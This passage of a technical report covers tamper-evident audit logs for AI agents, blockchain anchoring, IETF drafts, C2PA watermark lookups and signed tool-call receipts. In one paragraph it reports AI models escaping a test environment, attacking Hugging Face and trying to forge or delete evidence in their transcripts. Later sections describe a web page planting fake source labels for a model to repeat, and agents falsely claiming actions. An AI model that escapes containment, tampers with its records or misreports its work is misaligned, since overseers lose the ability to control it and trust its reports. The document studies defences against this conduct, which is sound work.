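| Public blockchain | That the chain keeps running | Anyone with the entry and its proof | None | Medium |

Bindschaedler and colleagues favour a blockchain for disputes between organisations that never agreed on a neutral party. For an internal audit, they think a hash chain on storage nobody can overwrite is enough. If two companies have already chosen an auditor, they accept that a transparency log or a timestamp authority may be cheaper and simpler.

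The entry "none" under prior agreement slightly understates what a blockchain requires. A verifier still has to know which account on the chain belongs to the firm's recorder, and the firm has to publish this outside the chain. The parties also have to agree on how to store and hand over the log entries. The shipping firm may already use a timestamp authority to sign its charts, so a blockchain seems hard to justify unless the firm regularly has disputes with strangers.

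A timestamp authority will stamp any hash and doesn't publish a list of the hashes it has stamped, so a dishonest firm could keep two logs from the start and get both stamped. A public log or blockchain makes the second log easier to discover.

No anchor can protect entries written after a break-in. Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey described this limit in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999), and Bindschaedler and colleagues adopt it. An intruder who takes full control of the firm's server at 10:00 can make the recorder write false entries from then on, and it will hash and anchor them correctly. If the last anchor went out at 9:58, he can also rewrite the entries made since then, unless another machine has a copy. More frequent anchoring shortens the period he can rewrite but can't eliminate it.

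The intruder may be the agent itself. In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Brömme cites an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, which found that agents had tried to forge, edit or delete evidence in their transcripts. An outside anchor would have made it harder to alter any records already anchored, though it would not have stopped the attack. The incident is a good reason to keep the recorder where the agent cannot access it.

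### A recorder for agent actions

Bindschaedler and colleagues built a recorder that combines the chain, the tree and a blockchain anchor. It intercepts each tool call and stores eight fields. The table gives their values for the rebooking.

| Field | Contents | Entry for the rebooking |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The tool and arguments that the model proposed | Move container 17 to the Antwerp ship |
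| Policy evaluation | The guardrails that checked the proposal, their verdicts and the policy version | Price limit passed, then referral to a person |
| Human approval | Who approved, when, and what the person saw | The duty manager and the wording on his screen |
| Execution | The exact command sent to the tool | The booking request with its parameters |
| Effects | The return value, change or error | A confirmation number and a new arrival date |
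| Context provenance | Sources and earlier tool results, with hashes, and the environment | The strike notice, the list of ships and the live booking system |
| Code provenance | Hashes of the agent, its tools and its add-ons | The releases of the assistant and the booking connector |
| Delegation provenance | The agent that made the request, its own log entry and the authority it passed on | Empty, unless the customer used an agent too |

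Recording intent, approval and execution separately is probably the most useful part of the design, because it lets the auditor check whether the assistant did what it proposed and whether the manager approved the same thing. The wording on the manager's screen also matters, because he was less likely to notice the problem if it didn't mention refrigeration. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a cryptographic signature for the approval, since anyone who can write to the log can type in a manager's name.

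The recorder leaves out the model's reasoning. Its designers argue that reasoning text varies between providers and versions and raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and that a provider's contract may forbid customers to log it. An investigator can therefore learn that the assistant never looked up refrigeration, but can't see the reasoning it generated at the time.

#### Showing an auditor only some events

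The recorder stores each event's full contents, or payload, separately from the chain. The chain holds a short record with the payload's hash and a few readable details, such as the tool's name and the time. The operator can encrypt the payloads so that an auditor investigating three events in a thousand can read only those three.

The keys come from a function that is easy to compute forwards and impractical to reverse. From a master secret, the recorder derives a key for each epoch, and from the epoch key it derives one for each event:

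$$K_t = \mathrm{HKDF}(\text{master}, \text{epoch}_t), \qquad k_{t,i} = \mathrm{HKDF}(K_t, \text{event}_i)$$

To disclose the rebooking, the firm gives the auditor that event's key. The auditor decrypts the payload, compares its hash with the one in the record, and follows the inclusion proof up to the anchor. An event key can't be used to work out any other key, so a cooperative audit doesn't expose other customers. If a court orders the firm to surrender the epoch key, though, that key exposes every event in the epoch.

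#### Speed, storage and detection

Bindschaedler and colleagues compared five configurations, each adding to the previous one, to find out what each layer contributes. They simulated agents making up to 10,000 tool calls and repeated the timing tests 30 times. For the detection tests, they tampered with a 10,000-event log at ten positions.

| Configuration | Median time per event (microseconds) | Bytes per event | Edits and deletions detected | Reordering detected | Forks detected |
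|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain JSON log | 20.3 | 272 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With the eight fields | 6.0 | 476 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With a hash chain | 48.2 | 477 | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| With Merkle trees | 48.8 | 512 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| With anchoring | 47.6 | 512 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The paper's abstract describes the full system as adding about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, but those figures are totals. The increase over a plain log is about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. Even the totals are small. At the median speed, recording 100,000 events would take under five seconds and about 51 megabytes. Adding the extra fields initially saves time because the binary format is quicker to write than JSON.

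The median doesn't reflect occasional slow events. Every 100 events, the recorder closes an epoch by building the tree and signing a transaction, which takes about 30 milliseconds. It could do this in the background.

The hash chain's 90 percent detection rate is less alarming than it looks, because the chain missed tampering at only one position out of ten, the last entry in the log. It would miss only the last entry in a log of any length. The Merkle tree detected tampering there too because it had stored a hash of that entry when the epoch ended.

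The column on forks is much more important, because a capable intruder would recompute the hashes instead of leaving a broken link. Neither the chain nor the tree detected this. Both versions of the log were internally consistent, and only the anchored roots showed which one came first. A hash chain without an outside copy therefore protects a firm mainly against careless tampering.

#### The price of anchoring

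The recorder's anchors go to a layer-2 chain, a cheaper network that bundles transactions and settles them on a main blockchain such as Ethereum. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that, with 100 events per epoch, this costs $2.30 per 100,000 events, compared with $6,885 on Ethereum itself. They measured the computing work in 100 transactions on a test network and multiplied it by assumed fees, so the dollar amounts will change with the market.

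Smaller epochs cost more but leave less time for tampering. At one event per second, an epoch of 10 events closes every 10 seconds and raises the cost to $22.95, while an epoch of 1,000 takes about 17 minutes and lowers it to 23 cents. When events are infrequent, the firm would do better to anchor at fixed times. If the shipping assistant makes one tool call a minute, for example, an epoch of 100 events takes more than an hour and a half to close.

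Brömme recommends anchoring important events individually, such as approvals, data transfers and permission changes, and anchoring routine messages in periodic batches. At these prices, cost is a weak reason to be selective. Brömme's other reasons, privacy and noise, are more persuasive, since Ojewale and colleagues expect busy systems to generate millions of records that somebody has to search.

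#### Limits of the evidence

These results come mostly from simulated work. The study's only real data were 38 events from five runs of a coding agent. In those runs, the full system added about 14 microseconds to a baseline of 2.4 microseconds. The runs contained no approvals or delegation, the events supporters of logs care about most.

Bindschaedler and colleagues also didn't test signed digests or timestamp authorities. Their experiment therefore supports anchoring in general, while the case for a blockchain in particular depends on their comparison of who has to trust whom. Brömme's paper proposes an architecture but reports no experiments, so it can't supply the missing evidence.

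### Audit fields in the IETF drafts

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Several drafts on agent records appeared there in 2026. IETF drafts are works in progress that expire after six months, and most of the ones on agent records have no official backing.

One has got further than the rest. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, describe an Agent Identity Management System, or AIMS, built from existing standards for identifying software and granting it access. By September 2026, an IETF working group had adopted the draft of Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with a version of its own. The July text requires tamper-evident logs in which audit events record at least:

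- the agent's authenticated identifier
- the user or system it acts for, if there is one
- the resource or tool
- the action requested and the decision to allow or refuse it
- the time and an identifier that links related events
- any risk assessment that influenced the decision
- any later withdrawal of access, and its cause

This list is for security staff. A log with only the required fields would show whether the shipping assistant had permission to query the delay database, but it wouldn't include the tool's result, so it wouldn't help the auditor decide between four days and nine. The firm would also need something like the effects field in the flight recorder.

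Kasselman and colleagues also argue that if the duty manager clicks an approval button in a harness, the click alone doesn't authorise anything. The harness must tie the click to a grant from the server that controls access. An auditor could then check the approval against the server's own record instead of relying on the harness's log.

Kühlewind and Birkholz propose four types of record. Interaction records cover prompts, answers, approvals and refusals. Action records describe what happened at the point where a tool call took effect. Delegation records show who passed authority to whom, and authorisation records track changes in permission over time. All four share an identifier, and each record points to the event before it, so an auditor can trace the rebooking back to the customer's request even if several companies hold parts of the trail.

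*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) defines a simpler JSON format whose required fields include the agent's identity, the class of action, the outcome and a level of trust. Records form a hash chain, and signatures are optional. Bindschaedler and colleagues criticise an IETF draft with this design because it lacks Merkle trees, anchoring and any way to disclose single events. Signatures would help to identify the writer, but the firm could still rewrite its own log and sign it again.

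Two further IETF drafts cover narrower needs. One, on agent conversations, defines a signed format into which developers could convert the differing logs of existing agents. The other, on "proof of behavior", adds signed receipts and a policy check required before the action. The overlap between all these drafts suggests broad agreement on the basics, but an auditor who collects logs from several companies would still have to reconcile their formats.

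### When the operator wants to rewrite the log

The most obvious objection to a separate log is that the firm under investigation keeps it. Anchoring partly answers this objection, because once a root is held outside the firm, nobody inside can change the entries beneath it without detection. Until then, the firm can write whatever it likes. It could also delay an anchor until it knows whether a customer has complained, so Bindschaedler and colleagues want an outside observer to watch for gaps in the anchoring schedule.

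A firm could also anchor two logs under two identities and later show the more flattering one, so it has to publish its recorder's identity in advance. If two different roots for the same epoch appear under that identity, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence of misconduct.

It is better for someone other than the operator to keep the log. Brömme points out that if a tamper-evident log stays inside the operator's own systems, everyone else still has to trust the operator. In one IETF draft, the operator issues the records and an independent "evidence custodian" keeps them. Before accepting the records, the custodian checks the hash chain, the order of events and whether any entries are missing from the sequence. This should make it very difficult to change records later, but the custodian can't tell from these checks whether an entry was true when the operator wrote it.

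Kühlewind and Birkholz would also have outside services record the requests they receive. The shipping line would then have its own record of the rebooking, which the firm couldn't alter. They admit this fails if every party colludes or a service refuses to keep records. They also allow a less demanding arrangement in which each agent's operator runs its own store and exchanges records with the others, but this puts more trust in the operators.

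### Lost payloads

A log's root hash on a blockchain may outlive the firm, but the log's contents can't be recovered from it. If the payload store is destroyed and nobody has a copy, the hash shows only that a log existed. Embedded records are less vulnerable to this loss because everyone who receives the file also receives a copy of the record.

The firm can guard against lost payloads with ordinary record-keeping. It needs copies on separate machines and a written agreement on who holds the payloads and when they must produce them. If a payload disappears but the short event record survives, the auditor can still see the tool, the time and the hash, and the firm has to explain why it can't produce a payload it evidently once had. If the payloads are encrypted, losing the master secret is as bad as losing the payloads themselves, although some operators may want to destroy keys deliberately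 to comply with erasure rules.

### Readers who have only the file

The colleague at the other company still can't use the log on his own, and he wouldn't know which entries to ask for. Supporters of logs have several ways to help him, but all depend on the firm's cooperation.

Ojewale and colleagues suggest that a firm publish signed pointers. Each pointer would give the log's location, the entry number and a few harmless details, such as the model's version and the hash of the output. The colleague could hash his copy of the chart, compare the result with the published hash and learn which model produced the chart, while the customer's question stayed private. If he needed more, the firm could export a small part of the log with its proofs.

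*AIVS* (Stone, 2026) packs such an export into a single archive with the hash-chained log, a signature, a manifest and a script that checks them. The script needs only a standard Python installation. Including it is convenient, but a dishonest firm could supply a script that always reports success, so a careful recipient would run a checking program from somebody else. The paper also defines a six-field statement of about 200 bytes, which the firm could easily embed in the chart's metadata.

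That combination seems sensible for files that are passed on unchanged. But if the customer sent a screenshot, her colleague has neither a pointer nor a matching hash, so he can't find the entry in the firm's log unless something in the picture itself identifies it.

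## The case for linking a marked output to a stored record

Supporters of linked records want readers to be able to use a picture, or even a screenshot of it, to find its record in a store that outsiders can query.

Metadata can hold a detailed history but is easily lost, while a watermark survives more handling but has room for very little. OpenAI uses both for its images, and its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains why: "These two systems reinforce each other." A linked record goes further by using the watermark to hold an identifier that leads to a signed record of any length.

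### Watermarks and fingerprints

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the watermark that Google DeepMind built for AI-generated images. A program called an encoder makes small changes to the pixels of a finished image, and a decoder later looks for those changes. The encoder works with any image generator because it runs after generation. The decoder needs only the marked image, not the original or the prompt.

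The hidden message is called the payload. Gowal and colleagues describe a trade-off between the payload's size, the mark's robustness and the quality of the picture. A large, robust payload would be easy to embed if the mark could be visible, but an invisible mark can hold much less. Meta's Pixel Seal, for example, stores 256 bits (32 bytes), which is enough to identify a manifest but not to contain one.

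Some watermarks are even simpler and show only that a particular company's tool processed the image. That would help the colleague, but it wouldn't lead him to a record.

A fingerprint, unlike a cryptographic hash, is designed so that similar pictures get similar codes. Because it doesn't alter the picture, it also works for files published years ago. However, it is useful only once someone finds a similar stored fingerprint. C2PA calls watermarks and fingerprints soft bindings when they connect a manifest to content.

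### Recovering the record from a screenshot

Before releasing the chart, the firm has to add the watermark, write the mark's identifier into the manifest, sign the manifest and put a copy in a manifest repository, which is a searchable store of manifests. It adds the watermark first because the mark alters pixels that the manifest's hash will cover.

Suppose the customer pastes a screenshot of the chart into a chat and her colleague saves it. Under the procedure that C2PA has published, his software would do the following:

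1. It looks for watermarks made with methods on C2PA's list and reads the identifier. If there is no mark, it can compute a fingerprint.
2. It chooses a repository, either from a list in its settings or by asking a service that maps marks to repositories.
3. It sends the repository the identifier and the name of the watermarking method. If it can't read the mark itself, it can upload the whole image.
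4. It receives a list of candidates, up to 10 by default. Each has a manifest's identifier and may have a similarity score from 0 to 100.
5. It fetches the manifest, sometimes from a second repository that the first one named.
6. It checks the signature, and then whether the manifest fits the picture.

The last check can't use the hard binding, because a screenshot's bytes never match the original file's. C2PA suggests storing a fingerprint in the manifest and comparing it with that of the picture being checked. This catches a forger who copies the mark from the firm's chart onto an unrelated image.

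The fingerprint check may not catch a small edit. If somebody changes the "4" on the chart to a "9" and takes a screenshot, the picture barely changes, so a fingerprint loose enough to match screenshots will probably match this one too. To catch the edit, the colleague would have to compare the chart with the delay figures in the recovered manifest himself.

The chart is also hard to mark. Google's help page *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* lists "very simple or abstract content" among the reasons that a check for Google's watermark can be inconclusive, and the chart is just a few bars on a white background. An ordinary plotting program probably drew it, so no image model would have added a mark. The firm would have to buy a watermarking tool and test it on charts, or rely on fingerprints.

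### What OpenAI and Google changed in May 2026

On May 19, 2026, OpenAI announced that images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its developer interface would carry Google's SynthID watermark as well as C2PA manifests. It also opened a preview of a public tool that checks an uploaded image for both. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (Ali, 2026) found the marks in images posted from April 25, before the announcement.

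The same day, Richardson and Kohli (2026) announced in *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited* that Google's Gemini app was starting to check C2PA manifests. The app could already check for SynthID watermarks, and Google extended that check to Search, with Chrome to follow within weeks. By then Google had marked over 100 billion images and videos with SynthID, and Kakao and ElevenLabs were adopting it too. OpenAI added SynthID to audio in July and announced an extension to text in the EU in October.

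These changes strongly support the argument that metadata and watermarks should back each other up. They give much less support to linked records, because neither announcement describes a way to get from a SynthID mark to a stored manifest. The sample response in OpenAI's developer page *Content provenance* has separate results for the manifest and the watermark. The manifest result gives the issuer, the model and the time. The watermark result also has fields for the model and the time, so a mark may provide slightly more than a yes or no, but still far less than a manifest, which can list inputs and edits.

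According to Google, Gemini doesn't support manifests stored separately from the file. If the colleague gave Gemini his screenshot, he wouldn't get the firm's manifest, even if the firm had marked the chart and stored the manifest as C2PA recommends.

The two companies' tools also don't recognise each other's marks. As of August 2026, Gemini recognised SynthID only in content from Google's AI tools, and OpenAI limits its checker to signals from OpenAI's products. Anyone with a picture of unknown origin has to try both checkers, and Gemini allows roughly 10 image checks a day.

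OpenAI is right to draw no conclusion from a negative result, because the signals may have been lost. Google, however, tells users that a missing mark means its AI did not create or edit the image, although it admits on the same help page that a mark may become undetectable after many alterations.

### How well the marks survive

In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) put Pixel Seal marks on 500 AI-generated images and then damaged copies in three ways. To simulate a screenshot shared on social media, they shrank each image to 75 percent of its size, compressed it and enlarged it again. They counted a mark as present if the decoder recovered at least three quarters of its bits, since guessing would recover about half.

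| Treatment | Share of bits correct in the worst image | Wrong bits out of 256 | Marks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3% | 7 | 500 of 500 |
| JPEG compression at quality 80 | 97.3% | 7 | 500 of 500 |
| 10% crop, then resizing | 90.2% | 25 | 500 of 500 |
| Simulated screenshot | 90.6% | 24 | 500 of 500 |

This is a very good result for detection. A lookup is more demanding, though, because an identifier with 25 wrong bits is a different identifier. A linked system therefore has to use part of the payload for error correction, or search for the nearest identifier in the store. Gowal and colleagues likewise distinguish the accuracy of individual bits from the accuracy of the full code. The test also covered only one watermark, which wasn't SynthID.

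There is less evidence from real platforms. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) uploaded 17 files from ten AI tools to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube on September 21, 2026, and downloaded the posts where they could. The platforms had stripped most of the provenance signals, but the signals that OpenAI's and Google's checkers read seemed to survive. The test is close to the colleague's situation, and its result strongly favours watermarks over metadata. However, only three of the ten tools used SynthID, and the preprint doesn't give a survival rate.

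The platforms didn't always use the signals they received. They labelled only 36 of 59 uploads as AI-generated. TikTok and YouTube labelled none of the files from OpenAI, although Rijsbosch and colleagues list a C2PA manifest and SynthID among the signals OpenAI's tools embed.

Ali, of the Alan Turing Institute, ran the first outside evaluation of SynthID on OpenAI's images. He took 200 images from X that appeared to come from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 model and 200 older human-made images from Flickr. X had removed the C2PA data from every AI image. OpenAI's checker found SynthID in 36 of the AI images and none of the human-made ones.

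All 36 came from the 55 images posted on or after April 25, so the checker found a mark in about 65 percent of those. This may differ from the share of marks that survived, because some of the other 19 images may never have had one. People may have generated them before OpenAI started marking, or with another company's model. The absence of false positives is encouraging, but with a sample of only 200 images, the true false positive rate could still be as high as 1.83 percent at the 95 percent confidence level.

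A watermark helps most when a platform has carelessly stripped the manifest, and much less when somebody is determined to hide where a picture came from. Nemecek and colleagues point to the winning entry in a 2024 watermark-removal contest, which removed a variety of marks by redrawing the picture with a generative model, while keeping the quality high. Gowal and colleagues accept that perfect security is impossible and try to make attacks require a lot of resources.

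### False matches in a large repository

A fingerprint lookup compares the picture with every record in the store, so even a tiny error rate adds up. If the store holds $N$ unrelated items and each has a chance $p$ of matching by accident, the expected number of wrong candidates is

$$N \times p = 100{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} = 100$$

With an error rate of one in a million, each query against 100 million stored items produces about 100 wrong candidates. C2PA's interface returns 10 candidates by default, so the right manifest might not be among them. If the repository picked those 10 at random from the 101 matches, it would include the right one about one time in ten. A sensible repository would return the highest-scoring matches first, which helps a lot if the right record scores highest.

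A second, independent check also helps. If it wrongly accepts one unrelated picture in a thousand, it cuts the 100 wrong candidates to an average of 0.1 per query. Repeating the same fingerprint comparison would remove none of them, because they have all passed it already. The number of wrong candidates also grows with the size of the store. At the original error rate, a repository as large as Google's 100 billion marked images and videos would return 100,000 wrong candidates per query.

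These sums assume that the stored pictures are unrelated, but the shipping firm's charts all come from the same template. A query with the colleague's screenshot might return this invented answer:

```json
{
  "matches": [
    { "manifestId": "rotterdam-delays-6-september", "similarityScore": 97 },
    { "manifestId": "rotterdam-delays-7-september", "similarityScore": 96 }
  ]
}
```

Both manifests have valid signatures from the right firm, but the wrong one has the higher score. If the colleague accepts the wrong manifest, he'll compare the chart with the previous day's figures and may conclude that the firm altered something. This error is much more likely than a match with a stranger's holiday photo, and harder to notice.

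A watermark with a unique identifier avoids most of this. If an unmarked picture decodes to 256 random bits, the chance that at least three quarters of them match a given identifier is less than one in a thousand trillion. Even a search of 100 million identifiers would then produce a false match less than once in ten million queries. Real decoders may behave less randomly, but the margin for error is large. For charts, invoices and other documents that look alike, the firm should use a fingerprint only as a fallback or to check a watermark's result.

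A watermark that shows only whether a company's tool made an image has a different error rate, which applies once per image and doesn't depend on the size of any store. Gowal and colleagues evaluated their external version of SynthID at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. At that setting, a platform that checked a million unmarked images would wrongly flag about 1,000 of them.

### When the manifest and the watermark disagree

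If two signals are supposed to back each other up, somebody has to decide what happens when they conflict. Nemecek and colleagues produced such conflicts on purpose, without stealing a key or breaking a hash. They generated images with Stable Diffusion XL, marked them with Pixel Seal, and signed them with a manifest that recorded an edit in a photo program but didn't mention AI.

They then submitted one of these images to Content Credentials Verify, a public checking tool, which displayed it as edited by a human. The only warning was that the tool didn't recognise the researchers' homemade certificate, and a certificate from a recognised authority would have prevented that warning. The tool doesn't check for watermarks, so it couldn't detect the conflict.

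Nemecek and colleagues argue that C2PA's specification permits this omission. That may slightly overstate the problem, because C2PA's guidance requires a standard manifest to record whether somebody created the file or opened an existing one. Their misleading manifest recorded neither, so a stricter validator might have flagged it. But a forger could easily satisfy the rule by truthfully recording that he had opened an existing image of unknown provenance, and the viewer would still not learn whether AI was used.

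Their remedy is to read both signals and compare them. The table, adapted from their scheme, shows what a verifier could reasonably conclude in each case.

| Manifest | AI watermark found | No AI watermark found |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, discloses AI | The signals agree, so treat the image as AI-generated or AI-edited | Accept the signer's disclosure, since the mark may be lost or may never have existed |
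| Valid, no mention of AI | The signals conflict, so withhold any "authentic" label and investigate | The signer's statement is the only evidence |
| Missing or invalid | An AI tool probably processed the image, but its history is unknown | No conclusion |

The joint check classified all 3,500 test images correctly, but the test was easy. The researchers had made every image themselves and included no camera photographs. They knew which watermark to look for, and the damage they applied to the images never destroyed a mark. The result shows that the comparison is simple to program, but a platform would face dozens of watermarking methods, some of which it couldn't read.

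A conflict between a manifest and a watermark doesn't prove fraud. A designer might open an AI-generated picture that a social network has already stripped of its manifest, correct the colours and export it with a new manifest. The new manifest would accurately record her edits, even though the watermark correctly shows that the picture was AI-generated. A real photo could also get an AI watermark if the photographer used an AI tool to remove a lamp post, since Google says its mark can mean AI created or edited only part of an image. More worryingly, someone could copy an AI watermark onto a genuine photo to discredit it.

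The verifier should therefore show both findings without automatically preferring either. The manifest is good evidence of who signed the file and what they claimed. The watermark is good evidence that an AI tool processed some of the content, provided that nobody transplanted it. If the watermark contains an identifier, the verifier can also fetch the manifest stored under that identifier and compare its history with the one in the embedded manifest. C2PA recommends this comparison for cases where an attacker has replaced the embedded manifest but left the watermark intact. If the conflict remains, someone should ask the signer for the original file.

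### Who runs the repository

C2PA specifies how software should query a repository but not who should run one. Its examples include news organisations, vendors of watermarking tools, and a company that keeps a store for its own production line. None is ideal for the shipping chart's manifest. A news organisation has no reason to store it, a vendor may drop the firm when the contract ends, and the firm could quietly delete the manifest after the complaint.

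If the repository closes, every copy of the chart still contains the mark, but the lookup fails. If the watermark's vendor closes too and never published its decoder, nobody can even read the identifier.

The firm can reduce this risk cheaply by depositing copies in several repositories, including at least one that it doesn't control. C2PA's system allows this. The manifest is signed and contains the watermark's identifier, so a reader can check the signature and the identifier without trusting whoever stored the copy.

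Open deposits also let attackers register false records. In one of C2PA's scenarios, an attacker makes the original watermark in a journalist's recording unreadable, adds a new one and registers a false manifest under it. The lookup then works as designed but returns the false manifest. C2PA expects the listener to notice that the wrong person signed it. That's a reasonable expectation when the recording comes from a famous broadcaster, but the colleague has never heard of the shipping firm and wouldn't know whose signature to expect.

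### What a lookup reveals

Looking up a stored record reveals to the repository that someone at a particular internet address has a copy of a particular chart, whereas an embedded manifest can be read without revealing anything to anyone. If a browser looked up every marked picture automatically, as C2PA envisages, the repositories would collect a partial record of what each person looks at.

A lookup reveals less when the user's software can read the watermark itself, because it then sends only the identifier and the method's name. Otherwise the user has to upload the picture, as OpenAI's and Google's public tools require. Google also asks users to sign in. An employee who wants to check a confidential chart may not be allowed to upload it.

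Companies have a security reason to keep decoders on their own servers. An attacker with unlimited access to a decoder can keep altering an image until the mark disappears, so Gowal and colleagues suggest measures such as limiting the number of queries. Giving readers more privacy may therefore weaken the watermark's protection.

The firm also has to consider what the repository discloses. By default, C2PA's interface returns the manifest and any earlier ones stored with it, and anyone with a screenshot could request them. The interface lets a repository require a login for the detailed manifest, but the colleague would then get only the redacted public one, which may well omit the delay figures he needs to check the chart.

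## Whether a tool result's source should travel through the model

A reader can check the shipping chart against its manifest byte by byte. Nobody can check a tool result this way, because the model writes something new from it. The customer sees only a sentence that the model based on the database's reply, so the record has to connect two texts that don't match.

Suppose the query returned a single row, with an average wait of 9 days and a median wait of 4, and the model took the number from the wrong column and wrote "The average wait at Rotterdam is 4 days." To find the error, the auditor has to trace the sentence back to the row. The firm could give the row a source label and have the model copy it into the answer, or the harness could keep the label in its own records without passing it through the model.

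### The life of a tool call

The query goes through five steps:

1. The model's output contains a request to run the delay query, with the arguments and an identifier, here call_31.
2. The harness sends the request to the database connector.
3. The connector returns the row.
4. The harness adds the row to the model's context (the text the model works from) as the result of call_31.
5. The model writes its answer.

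For steps 2 and 3, many harnesses use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools. MCP requires each request to have its own identifier and the response to repeat it. The row may therefore come back as the answer to request 17 while the model's context lists it under call_31, and only the harness can match the two. If the connector asks for more information first, MCP's *Tools* (2026) requires the harness to retry under a new number, so a single call can end up with three identifiers.

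The harness, the connector and the model can each add source information, and one of them can do so at almost every step. The harness can add the customer's account to the request, and the connector can name the table and the row. The harness can then put a label next to the row in the model's context, and the model can cite that label in its answer. Afterwards the harness can log the whole exchange. It matters which of them writes each piece of information, because the model can get a label wrong in ways that an ordinary program can't.

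### Source fields in MCP results

The connector's reply might look like this in simplified form:

```json
{
  "id": 17,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [{
      "type": "text",
      "text": "Rotterdam: average wait 9 days, median wait 4 days"
    }],
    "structuredContent": {
      "port": "Rotterdam", "average_wait_days": 9, "median_wait_days": 4
    },
    "_meta": {
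      "io.modelcontextprotocol/serverInfo": {
        "name": "port-delays", "version": "2.4"
      },
      "com.example/source": "delays table, row 8812"
    }
  }
}
```

The `_meta` field holds extra information that the two programs exchange. MCP's maintainers recommend that every result identify the server there, as this one does. The row number is the firm's own addition. A tool can also return a link to a file or other resource, with the date it last changed.

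None of this proves where the data came from. The server reports its own name and the protocol doesn't verify it, so an impostor's connector could also use the name "port-delays". The maintainers intend the name for display, logging and debugging, and advise against relying on it for security decisions.

The label also may not reach the model, because harnesses and libraries differ in what they pass on. For example, the library described in HexDocs' *MCP Server Data Structures Documentation* keeps structured content out of the model's context and reserves it for the user interface. The firm can't assume that a label in one of these fields will appear in the answer, or that it won't.

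A proposal co-written by GitHub and OpenAI would go further. An early version adds an attribution field to results, markers for private or sensitive data, and rules that keep those markers in force for the rest of the session. It also allows separate labels for each item in a mixed result, such as a page of search hits. The proposal was still a draft in March 2026, and MCP's index did not list it as accepted or final that November. The maintainers plan the next release for March 30, 2027, and want every proposal in it to be final two and a half months earlier. A standard attribution field is therefore at least months away.

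### Asking the model to cite its sources

There is a good argument for passing the label through the model anyway. The model is the only component that handles both the row and the finished sentence, so it is the obvious place to record the connection between them. A citation in the text also survives copying. If the customer pastes the paragraph into an email, her colleague will see "delays table, row 8812" and can ask the firm about the row, even though he can't open it.

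Some model providers' APIs return citations in fields separate from the answer. Depending on the provider, these fields may contain a document's identifier, a web address or the position of a passage. Software can then check that the cited passage exists without interpreting the prose, although the model still chose which passage to cite.

MCP already depends on models to copy identifiers correctly. It has no sessions, so a server that manages a shopping cart returns a basket number, and the model passes that number back in its next call. A mistyped basket number should cause an immediate error, but a wrong source label causes none, and the customer has little reason to doubt a citation that looks normal.

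Models also leave labels out. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, tested NabaOS, a system that asks the model to tag every factual claim with the receipt number of the relevant tool call and the kind of evidence behind the claim: direct tool output, inference from tool output, or none. Claude supplied the tags in about 92 percent of cases, GPT-4 in 88 percent and open-weight models in 85 percent. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so current models may well do better. These figures measure only whether the tags were present, not whether they were correct. Even a correct tag doesn't guarantee a true claim. The Rotterdam sentence, for example, could correctly cite row 8812 and still be false.

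A tool result can also contain fake labels. The port's strike notice is a web page, and whoever edits it could add the line "Source: delays table, row 8812, verified". The model might repeat that line because it reads the page's text in the same context as the harness's labels. The harness can look up every cited label in its own records, but this catches only labels that don't exist or that belong to a different source. If the page copies a real label, somebody has to compare the contents.

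Labels take up context as well. A standard random identifier has 36 characters, so labeling each row of a 500-row query result would add 18,000 characters. The harness could avoid most of this by using short labels such as "r1" and keeping the full identifiers itself. Model-written citations still seem worth having for readers who get only the text, as long as the firm treats them as claims to check.

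### Receipts from the harness

In NabaOS, the harness runs the tool and signs a receipt before the model sees the result. For the delay query, a simplified receipt would contain:

```json
{
  "id": "receipt-5f2c",
  "tool_name": "port_delays",
  "input_hash": "hash of the port code and dates",
  "output_hash": "hash of the returned row",
  "result_count": 1,
  "facts": { "average_wait_days": 9, "median_wait_days": 4 },
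  "timestamp": "2026-09-07T09:13:50Z",
  "signature": "the harness's signature"
}
```

The model gets the row and the receipt's number but not the signing key. If the model cites a query that never ran, the harness finds no receipt with that number. The harness can also compare the answer with the extracted facts. It would catch the Rotterdam mistake if it compared averages with averages, but not if it only checked whether the receipt contained a 4.

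Basu describes the signature as covering the number of results, but the published formula leaves out both that number and the facts. Someone could change the 9 in the receipt without invalidating the signature, and the auditor would notice only by checking the stored row. The signature is also an HMAC, a keyed hash that uses the same secret key for signing and checking, so the firm can't let the colleague check a receipt without also enabling him to forge one.

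To test NabaOS, Basu wrote 1,800 agent responses in four languages and planted errors in 1,200 of them. The system caught 94.2 percent of references to calls that never happened, 89.1 percent of misstated facts and 78.4 percent of invented web sources, and it wrongly flagged 4 percent of the clean responses. The paper reports an overall detection rate of 91 percent, but the six kinds of error appeared equally often and their separate rates average about 87 percent. Basu also acknowledges that planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones.

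*Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) puts the signing key further out of reach, in a separate program between the harness and the tool servers. This program signs a receipt for every call and records whether the tool rejected the call, failed while running it, or completed it. A small language model then checks whether the answer claims an action that no receipt for a successful call supports. The checker was 93 percent accurate on 250 prepared cases. In 60 live turns, it caught 25 of the 26 false claims but also flagged 13 of the 34 good answers, which lowered its accuracy to 77 percent.

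So about a third of its live warnings were false alarms. That may be tolerable for an assistant that moves containers, where a false claim of success is expensive, but would be irritating in a customer chat. Maxwell's checker would also have passed the Rotterdam sentence, because it checks only claims to have done something. The receipts cover only calls that go through the proxy, so an agent with direct access to a command line could act without leaving a receipt.

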